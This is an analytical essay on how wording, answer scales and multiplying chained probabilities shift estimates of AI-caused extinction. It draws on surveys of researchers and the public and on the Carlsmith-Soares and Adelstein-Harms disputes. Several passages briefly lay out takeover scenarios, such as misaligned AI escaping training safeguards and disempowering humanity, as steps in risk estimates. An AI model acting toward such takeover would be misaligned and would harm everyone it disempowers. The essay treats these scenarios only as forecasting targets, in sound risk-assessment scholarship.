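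Restating a probability can change how someone evaluates it, which can then lead them to change the probability itself. When Bensinger told Carlsmith that a 5% risk amounted to 95% confidence in avoiding disaster, he was asking him to look at the same number from the other side. If Carlsmith had then decided that 95% was too confident and raised his estimate of the risk, the rewording would have changed his probability too. Experiments with minced beef cannot show how often people revise their estimates in this way.

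### Why the wording might change an estimate

A question about living to 85 may make people think about living. In the third study by Payne and colleagues, people wrote down their thoughts before giving a probability, and those asked about living to 85 listed more thoughts about being alive. Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, offered a similar explanation for a different result. They found that people tend to judge a familiar event more likely than an unfamiliar one, and also to judge the opposite of the familiar event more likely than the opposite of the unfamiliar one. They suggested that people look mainly for evidence in favour of the outcome they are asked about, and that such evidence is easier to find when the subject is familiar.

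If forecasters do this, asking about catastrophe raises their estimate of the risk and asking about survival lowers it. Carlsmith's positive version would then make his readers less worried. A reader who has never considered how humanity might respond to a trillion-dollar AI disaster should take into account any new reasons she thinks of for why the response might succeed, but it would be a mistake not to make a similar effort to imagine how it could fail.

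People may also report a different probability from the one they believe. Comerford and Robinson found that 21 of the 228 people under 65 who gave a probability for living to that age expressed complete certainty that they would. Of these, 18 had answered 100% to the question about living, and only three had answered 0% to the question about dying. Some of the 18 probably knew that they could die earlier and rounded up. A forecaster who believes humanity has a 97% chance of survival and rounds it to 100% barely changes that number but removes the entire risk. If the question had asked about catastrophe, she might have written 3%. This rounding makes positive wording especially unsuitable for small risks.

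Carlsmith had in mind a reluctance to affirm claims, which has the opposite effect. People who are reluctant to affirm that humanity will survive give survival a lower probability, which implies a higher risk. If the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite total less than 100%, that fits this explanation but does not show that reluctance is the cause, since confusion can also produce such totals, as Mandel's trainees show.

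A total below 100% is not always a mistake either. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe 3% and survival 90%. If both are her best estimates, she has contradicted herself. But she may mean that the evidence justifies at least 3% for catastrophe and at least 90% for survival, and that she cannot say how to divide the remaining 7% between them. She then puts the risk somewhere between 3% and 10%, which is coherent. A survey that recorded only her 3% would report the bottom of her range as her best guess.

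The wording can also be evidence. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie pointed out in 2006 that speakers choose between logically equivalent descriptions for a reason. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so hearing "half empty" gives a listener evidence that it used to be full. A listener who uses this evidence may reasonably give a different answer than she would after hearing "half full".

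The direction of this effect is harder to predict for estimates of catastrophe. A researcher who asks how likely AI is to destroy humanity may give the impression that informed people take the possibility seriously. Asking whether humanity will survive could give the same impression, since people seldom ask this about something they consider safe. Both questions might therefore raise the estimate. Someone who knows little about AI could reasonably treat the wording as evidence, unless she knows that the researcher chose it by tossing a coin. This explanation does not apply to Carlsmith rewording his own argument, because he could not learn anything from his own choice of words.

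### From survey volunteers to experts

Most participants in these studies were members of the public answering questions they had probably not thought about for long. Specialists in AI risk are likely to know that the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and can subtract if they see both questions together. Many have also settled on a number. Someone who has told interviewers for years that the risk is 10% will probably answer 90% to a question about survival, without reconsidering the evidence. Wording should affect such people least. It could have a much stronger effect on an expert in machine learning who has never put a number on extinction.

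Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to prevent these errors. Mandel's trainees on the senior course made errors about as large as those on the junior course, while a brief lesson in handling probabilities helped considerably. With only 43 people, his experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Teppa and colleagues found that wording affected younger people more than older ones, perhaps because old age is further away for them and they have less to base an estimate on. If so, forecasts of an unprecedented event decades from now could be even more sensitive to wording.

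Human extinction also differs from the events in the experiments because it has no precedent. Everyone knows people who lived to old age and people who died before it, so either wording can bring examples to mind. Even a terrorist attack, which Mandel used in 2005 to study whether people's probabilities are coherent, has many precedents. The lack of precedent makes extinction similar to the obscure questions on which people doubt both answers. For those questions, asking about survival would raise the estimated risk. But extinction also resembles the questions about personal death, since it is frightening, lies in the future and is easy to describe as either living or dying. In those studies, asking about survival in percentages lowered the estimated risk. A forecaster who wanted to correct her estimate for the wording would therefore not know whether to raise or lower it.

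## How question format changes survey estimates of AI risk

Unlike the experiments on living and dying, which changed the outcome named in the question, surveys about AI risk have mostly changed features such as the answer scale, the examples people see first, and whether they give a probability or a date. The largest recorded difference comes from a survey of the public, in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

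### One in 20 or one in 15 million

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and specialists on threats such as AI and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

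The tournament's 2023 report also covers a survey of 912 college graduates, who first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

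| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, the specialists' estimate of extinction was only six times the superforecasters'.

Since 5% and 1 in 20 are the same probability, changing the scale should make no difference. But the institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show which change lowered the answers. People also answered the odds question second, after they had already thought about extinction once.

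The examples may have worked by anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. They may also have helped people express their existing beliefs more accurately. Someone who believes extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write 5% because it looks small. If she then learns that her lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, she may realise that 5% is far more than she meant. In that case, the lower answer is the better record of her belief.

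The scale alone could have affected answers, even without any examples. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that people usually see percentages in forecasts of things like elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and see odds in connection with lotteries. The commenter thought that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low, while a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high. But people still gave very small answers when using percentages. The public sample's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

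Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more than the scale and suggested a test. One group would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five. Another would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as lightning at 0.0003%. The examples would be the likely cause of tiny answers if the percentage group gave them, and the scale would be if the odds group did.

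Neither median deserves much trust as an estimate of the risk. A person who sincerely gave extinction a 1 in 15 million chance would have to be more confident that humanity will survive AI, nuclear war and pandemics until 2100 than that a random newborn will not become president. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence. The 5% figure is no better supported, since the people who gave it abandoned it so readily. Their view of how much AI contributes to the risk changed far less than their estimates of the total risk, which fell sharply. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

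### Whether experts would do the same

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the question format had probably influenced tournament participants less. Most of the experts already had views on the risks, so the format could influence them less, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38%, so at least half of them were willing to give answers below 1%.

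Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also reported that after four months of discussion in the tournament, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, neither side had materially moved the other. But forecasts that withstand argument may depend on the question's format. A forecaster may defend her 3% against every objection and still have chosen it because she was thinking in percentages when she first considered the question.

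"Less affected" could still mean a large effect, since the public's answers changed by a factor of 750,000. One commenter replied that the employee would still be right if asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten thousandfold. The superforecasters' 1% would then become 1 in 100,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He added that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

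### Four questions for AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has tested several wordings on people who work in AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction at random. Nearly all also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to assume such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

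| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

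No two of these questions are logically equivalent, so a difference between their answers is not necessarily a framing effect. But some of the events include others, so only some combinations of answers are consistent. Any catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time, so the estimate with the deadline should be no higher than the one without it, and this holds for the means.

If humans fail to control advanced AI and this destroys humanity, then AI advances have destroyed humanity. The control question therefore describes only part of the broader event, which means it cannot be more likely. Yet answers to the control question had a higher mean and twice the median. If the two questions really had the same average answer, a gap in the means this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer answers, also found a higher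 mean for the control question, at 20.5% compared with 15.7% for the broader one.

Naming a particular cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have read the control question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. That conditional probability can be higher than the overall probability of extinction without any inconsistency.

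The question with five outcomes produced the lowest mean, even though it assumes that extremely capable machines exist and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction, both of which would be expected to raise the estimate. The format may explain the result. A researcher who has no idea and splits her probability evenly would give an extremely bad outcome 20%, but she would answer 50% on a question about a single event. Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose power to AI without the outcome being extremely bad.

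AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey treats the medians of 5% and 10% as evidence that the finding is robust. They show that the 5% figure did not depend on the peculiar wording of one question. But when many people answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% even when the distribution of answers changes considerably, and here the means ranged from 9% to 19%. All four questions asked for percentages and none offered examples of rare events, so their agreement cannot show how researchers would have answered in the format that produced 1 in 15 million.

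Grace and colleagues accepted that a similar effect might apply to their participants to some degree, though they thought expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also noted that researchers who had thought more about the risks gave a higher median probability of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). They took this as a sign that giving more examples of rare risks would be unlikely to produce radically lower answers. The argument is rather weak, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it, and the comparison didn't test the effect of seeing examples.

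AI Impacts fielded another wave in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Asking for a probability or a date

A survey about when an event will happen can fix the years and ask for the probability by each one, or fix the probabilities and ask for the year in which the event becomes that likely. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2040 should pair 50% with 2040 in either format. Both formats cover the same event and the same beliefs, so comparing them comes closer to isolating a framing effect than comparing the extinction questions does.

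Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher to one of two question formats for the whole survey. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-year group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the fixed-probability group gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The chance reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-year group and after 17 years in the fixed-probability group. The fixed-year format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

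Most people in the fixed-year group never named a date with a 50% chance, so the analysts inferred one by drawing a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. A different type of curve could widen or narrow the gap.

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against events fairly soon, unlike forecasts of extinction. When AI advances arrive earlier than people expect, the question format that produces earlier dates will look more accurate. The same format would look less accurate for a technology that arrives later than people expect. Similarly, which question about living to a given age worked better depended on the direction in which people were already wrong.

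Carlsmith's timelines premise uses the fixed-year format because it gives a probability for 2070. If he had instead estimated the year by which a given probability would be reached, he might have arrived at a higher probability for 2070, which would have raised the product of his six premises' probabilities.

### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap between two questions about automation. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another 774 researchers estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The earlier surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

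The 69-year gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations seems severely inconsistent, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

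Like the tournament's odds survey, this survey put examples before the question and changed several things at once. Adding an example does not always change the answers. Grace and colleagues gave two groups of researchers a definition of AI safety research, but included work on biased AI in only one group's definition. Both groups gave AI safety research about the same priority.

The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds an estimate that doesn't rely on asking for a forecast. Researchers said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. Extending that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years from asking directly about all tasks and 93 from asking about all occupations. The occupations estimate is therefore the outlier, though the 19-year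 figure assumes steady progress, which is doubtful.

### Events that may never happen

A later survey found no significant difference between the median forecasts from fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain. They compared the medians after fitting curves to the answers.

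The unfitted answers agree less well. When the question fixed the date at 2100, the public's median probability was 60%. When it fixed the probability at 90%, the median year was 2075, so a similar group of people gave a higher probability for a date 25 years earlier. The researchers' answers for 2100 were 70% in one format and 90% in the other.

The likely reason is that the fixed-probability format did not let people answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues warned that this may have made the forecasts too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone with that view thinks there is at most a 75% chance that AI will ever have it, so she cannot name a year by which she thinks it 90% likely. She must either make one up or enter one absurdly far in the future. Researchers who compare the dates at which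 people reach 50% could easily miss this problem, because it arises mainly at 90%.

The problem would be far worse for existential catastrophe. A person who gives extinction from AI a 5% chance over all time cannot name a year by which the chance reaches even 10%. Requiring a date would push her towards treating extinction as something that will happen eventually. Asking for the probability by a fixed year suits an event that most people expect never to happen, though nobody knows which format is more accurate in general.

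### An added assumption changes the event

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after Soares's Harvard talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took their question from the researcher survey but added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

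The instruction makes the question about a conditional probability. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe if companies proceed unimpeded and a 10% chance if governments step in, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. She can consistently answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to the original, so the difference would not be a framing effect.

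The added assumption is only one possible reason for the gap between the audience's 50% and the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, following a great deal of AI progress. They also picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences themselves.

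The ranges limited what the survey could detect. Everyone below 5% had to choose the same option, whether they meant 4% or 1 in 15 million. The middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which might have attracted people with no opinion. Because the median could only move by whole ranges, its rise from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change in the audience. The mean rose by about six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The question stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain this rise, but hearing the speaker may have made some people feel they should report more concern.

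Assumptions about AI progress can matter as much as assumptions about regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. When a survey doesn't specify the speed of progress, respondents have to weigh these cases themselves, and some may answer only for the case they consider most likely.

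A summary can also misstate the question people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to choose rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute has corrected its report to describe the 23% as a share of panellists.

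### The comparison these surveys leave out

None of these surveys asked one group for the chance of an existential catastrophe and another for the chance of avoiding it. The closest is the AI Impacts question that asked about five outcomes together, including good and bad ones. But it required the five probabilities to add up to 100%, so it could not show whether people's estimates would have done so without that requirement.

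The tournament's odds format would be a poor choice for comparing estimates of extinction with estimates of survival, because "a 1-in-X chance" suits an unlikely catastrophe but is an awkward way to describe likely survival. Someone who gives extinction a 1 in 15 million chance would have to express survival as 99.999993%. Almost anyone would round that to 100%, and the survey would then record a difference caused by the scale.

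## Why multiplying many steps can pull an estimate down

Most of the survey questions asked for a single probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Carlsmith instead multiplied six probabilities, and Soares's main complaint was that this method tends to give answers that are much too low. The complaint originated in a forecast about an American election.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

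In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He named six stages Trump would have to pass, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

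By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied only 25%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the mismatch to illustrate an error he had seen many times, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He thought people who do this adjust too little for the earlier stages having been passed, overlook other routes to the outcome, and tend to choose middling probabilities. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and advised people not to reason this way at all.

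Trump's victory does not prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The gap between Silver's 25% and the markets' 75% is better evidence, since both figures estimate Trump's chances once he had passed four stages. Even so, traders knew how convincingly he had passed them, while Silver had to average over every way he might. Raising the joint probability of the last two stages to 75% would also have increased the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%. To get a much higher number, Silver would have had to raise his probabilities for the earlier stages too.

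Silver became less doubtful as the campaign went on. His estimate of Trump's chances rose to about 5% in September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), and to 12% or 13% in early January, according to Fortune (2016). Iowa had not yet voted, so at least four stages remained, and a 50% chance at each would give only about 6%. Silver now seemed to rate Trump's chances in the later stages higher than he had when he could only imagine Trump surviving the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspected that people generally revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen.

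### Halving the answer with every step

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares put the problem as a piece of arithmetic. A forecaster who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every step will give answers near 50%, so with n steps the product will be near:

(1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ

If each step has a 50% probability, multiplying them gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worried that Carlsmith's probabilities came mostly from the multiple-stage fallacy.

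The coincidence is weak evidence that the number of steps determined Carlsmith's answers. If he had answered 50% at every step, his three-premise version would have given a probability eight times higher than his six-premise version, but the results were 4.6% and 5.1%. This agreement doesn't rule out an effect, because he deliberately made the versions consistent. However, his six probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of about 61%, so he was not simply answering 50% each time.

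Soares's own estimates illustrate this better. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower figure. His answers for that version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer version adds only the premise about incentives, which he gave 100%, so the two totals should have been equal. He chose the numbers quickly and rounded them to the nearest 5%, but the effect he had just described still lowered his estimate by eight points.

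Extra steps don't distort a coherent forecaster's estimate, but they may require higher probabilities than people are willing to give. For six equally likely steps to produce a 90% chance of the outcome, each must have a probability of 98.3%.

### Answers pulled towards 50%

Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially reluctant to give such high numbers. In March 2016, the market price implied that Trump had something like a 90% chance of passing one of his last two stages and an 80% chance of passing the other. Yudkowsky wrote that those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market.

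A simple model shows what this reluctance does to a product. Suppose p is the correct conditional probability of a step, and the forecaster moves her answer part of the way towards 50%:

stated probability = (1 − λ) × p + λ × 0.5

If λ is 0, she gives the correct number. If λ is 1, she always says 50%, as in Soares's arithmetic. The table shows what happens to a six-step argument when λ is 0.25.

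| Correct probability of each step | Stated probability | Correct product | Product of stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 27.5% | 0.006% | 0.04% |

The same habit of moderation halves the estimate in the first row and makes the one in the last row nearly seven times too high. It therefore lowers an estimate only if the correct conditional probabilities are mostly above 50%.

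When an argument has both high- and low-probability steps, an error of a given number of percentage points changes the product more if it is in a low-probability step. Stating 80% instead of 90% lowers the product by 11%, while stating 27.5% instead of 20% raises it by 37.5%. Making the second error in one step offsets making the first in nearly three.

Carlsmith's argument is mixed in this way. For the last premise, λ could not have been above 0.1, because a stronger pull would have made his 95% impossible to reach. Undoing a λ of 0.1 on all six premises raises his estimate only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Undoing a λ of 0.25 on the first five and leaving the last alone also gives 5.6%. The correction is small because undoing moderation lowers the two premises he put at 40%, which offsets much of the increase from the others. If his estimate is far too low, moderation is not the main cause.

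Moderation would lower the final estimate much more for someone who privately agreed with Soares. With a λ of 0.25, Soares's six probabilities would multiply to 33% instead of 69%. If a group of forecasters all moderated their answers this way, they would seem to agree more than they really did, mainly because the most worried members would have lowered their estimates the most.

### Steps that share a cause

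Weak conditioning can cause a large error even when every individual number looks reasonable. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, and all three depend on a hidden circumstance. There is a 30% chance that the circumstance is favourable, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance. The probability of any one step, considered alone, is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

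A forecaster who multiplies 41% by itself three times gets 7%. The correct probability that all three steps happen is:

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.224

The right answer, 22%, is more than three times as high. Each step that happens is evidence that the circumstance is favourable, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Chance that the circumstance is favourable, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps |
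|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 41% |
| Second | 66% | 66% |
| Third | 90% | 83% |

A forecaster can know all this and still adjust too little. If she moves only halfway from 41% to the correct figures for the second and third steps, her final estimate is 14%. That is more than a third too low, even though she conditioned on the earlier steps as the chain rule requires.

Soares thought Silver had made this kind of mistake. If a candidate who seems certain to fail gets through several stages, there is probably a reason, and the same reason will help him in later stages. Carlsmith replied that a good argument should make such a reason a premise. If Trump would get through because he is a skilled campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the chance that he is very skilled, then add the chance that he wins even though he isn't. In the three-step example, a premise like this would account for nearly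 all of the probability, because 21.9 of the 22.4 percentage points come from the favourable circumstance.

The shared cause is harder to identify in the case of AI. Carlsmith suggested a sudden or highly concentrated growth in AI abilities, civilisation's general incompetence at handling its problems, or "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The last concerns evidence rather than physical causes. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives, but if Eliezer Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one, a forecaster would have reason to trust him more on the other, so her probabilities for the two should be linked.

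Conditioning too weakly on earlier steps lowers an estimate only when the steps make each other more likely. A runner who sets a record pace in the first half of a marathon is less likely than usual to run a fast second half, so multiplying the separate chances of a fast first half and a fast second half gives an answer that is too high.

### The cryonics dispute

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimates about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and given each a probability. Yudkowsky called this "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it was an example of both weak conditioning and overlooked routes.

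In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier going wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he expected revival to involve running a simulation of the person's brain. He gave a low probability to this being too expensive, because a world able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers. Before building the model, he had also chosen a probability of success above which he would sign up for cryonics, and had hoped to reach it, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

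He conceded that it is "really hard" to imagine several surprising successes as vividly as if one had seen them, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how much work full conditioning would take. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that everything would go well through the end of the years a person spends frozen. If everything did go well, one likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would change most of the remaining probabilities. Kaufman would have had to consider such explanations for each of about thirty steps.

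Kaufman also admitted to a different mistake in his first version. He had included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, more than he believed. In a later version, he removed most of that probability, along with the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

### Routes outside the list

Even if the forecaster conditions every step correctly, the coverage gap remains, because her estimate omits other routes to the outcome, just as the engineer's flood estimate omitted earthquakes. In the three-step example, suppose the outcome has a 10% chance of happening some other way if any step fails. This adds 77.6% × 10%, or about eight percentage points, to the correct 22%. The forecaster should add a separate term for the other routes rather than raise the probabilities of the steps, because the extra points come from cases in which at least one step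 fails. She should add it carefully, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they see its forms listed separately.

Silver's list had a gap of this sort. His sixth stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make one unnecessary, as Arbital notes. Still, removing the sixth stage entirely would only have doubled Silver's product, to 3.1%. Yudkowsky, who wrote before the race was over, thought that overlooked routes had not been critical to this forecast.

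The size of the gap depends on the subject, so people who know the subject have to argue about it. Kaufman said he had left out other routes because he knew of none that mattered. He put physical revival, without a simulation, below 0.1%. Carlsmith argued that almost any story in which AI permanently takes power from humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Besides weak incentives, the main exception he mentioned was that people might fail to build safe systems even if doing so were easy. Soares was thinking mostly of accidental deployment, but also of strange and surprising ways events might not fit Carlsmith's definitions.

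### When an event really does need many steps

The chain rule still holds despite these faults. Carlsmith gave Soares the example of someone predicting that on next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, where the right response is to consider the parts and multiply. He thought that arguments differ in how many separate things they require, and that a good formulation shows that number without adding to it. For AI catastrophe, he thought three was close to the minimum: powerful AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve it.

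A single overall estimate can hide such requirements. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations for any reason. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The forecasters who read about the invasion gave the higher probability.

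A detailed story of an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to be true. Someone who writes out the steps can at least see that the whole story cannot be more probable than its least probable step.

Kaufman's evidence for multiplying steps came from business. Companies predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating the share who get through each stage and multiplying those shares. He said this works much better than guessing the final share directly. If 20% of visitors put something in their basket and 25% of those people pay, then 5% of visitors buy something. But the company can count the people who reach each stage, so its 25% is already conditional on the earlier stage. Nobody can count the civilisations that have built unsafe AI, so a forecaster has to imagine the condition.

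A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments on world events, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to use it. Other commenters disliked the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because a critic can use it to dismiss an argument just because it has stages, without showing which of its probabilities is wrong. That objection seems fair in Kaufman's case, since Yudkowsky did not identify any of Kaufman's numbers as wrong.

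### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

The dispute returned in early 2026, over a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways humanity might avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. The table restates them as steps towards catastrophe.

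| Step towards catastrophe | Probability, given the steps above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not make them safe | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods do not work either | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

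Adelstein expected the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and answered it in the review. He agreed that people can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages and being falsely modest about each one, but said they also commit the conjunction fallacy, so they can err in either direction. At each stage, he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards failed. He also thought his stages were less closely linked than Silver's, since Trump would very likely have passed all of Silver's stages if he had passed the first three.

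In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), the alignment researcher Max Harms accused Adelstein of all three faults Yudkowsky had described. Harms's best evidence concerned conditioning. The third step assumes that ordinary training, including reinforcement learning (rewarding an AI for good behaviour), has failed to make AI safe. Yet Adelstein's reasons for optimism at that step included using reinforcement learning to direct the AI's drives, so he had counted the same reason for hope twice. If he took the failure of ordinary training as a sign that the problem was harder and doubled the third probability to 60%, his total would double to 5.2%.

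The objection that Adelstein's probabilities are too close to 50% is less convincing. He puts three of his five steps towards catastrophe below 50%, and a pull towards the middle would have raised those three. His 90% for the first step means that λ is at most 0.2. Correcting all five steps for a λ of 0.2 would lower his estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%.

Harms also listed routes that the five steps leave out, such as people using a superintelligence as a weapon or humans gradually losing influence in competition with AI. Adelstein had considered misuse separately and given it about 8%, three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI. The 2.6% therefore leaves out most of his total estimate of the risk from AI.

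Harms also used the method he was criticising. He argued that a near miss would save humanity only if the AI was frightening and people noticed, united against it, won, and banned the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives a 33% chance of all five, far below Adelstein's 60%. Using 33% would raise the estimate of catastrophe from 2.6% to 4.4%. But these steps are probably linked too, since a government able to win such a fight would be more likely to enforce a ban afterwards. Like Adelstein, Harms would need to show that he had estimated each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

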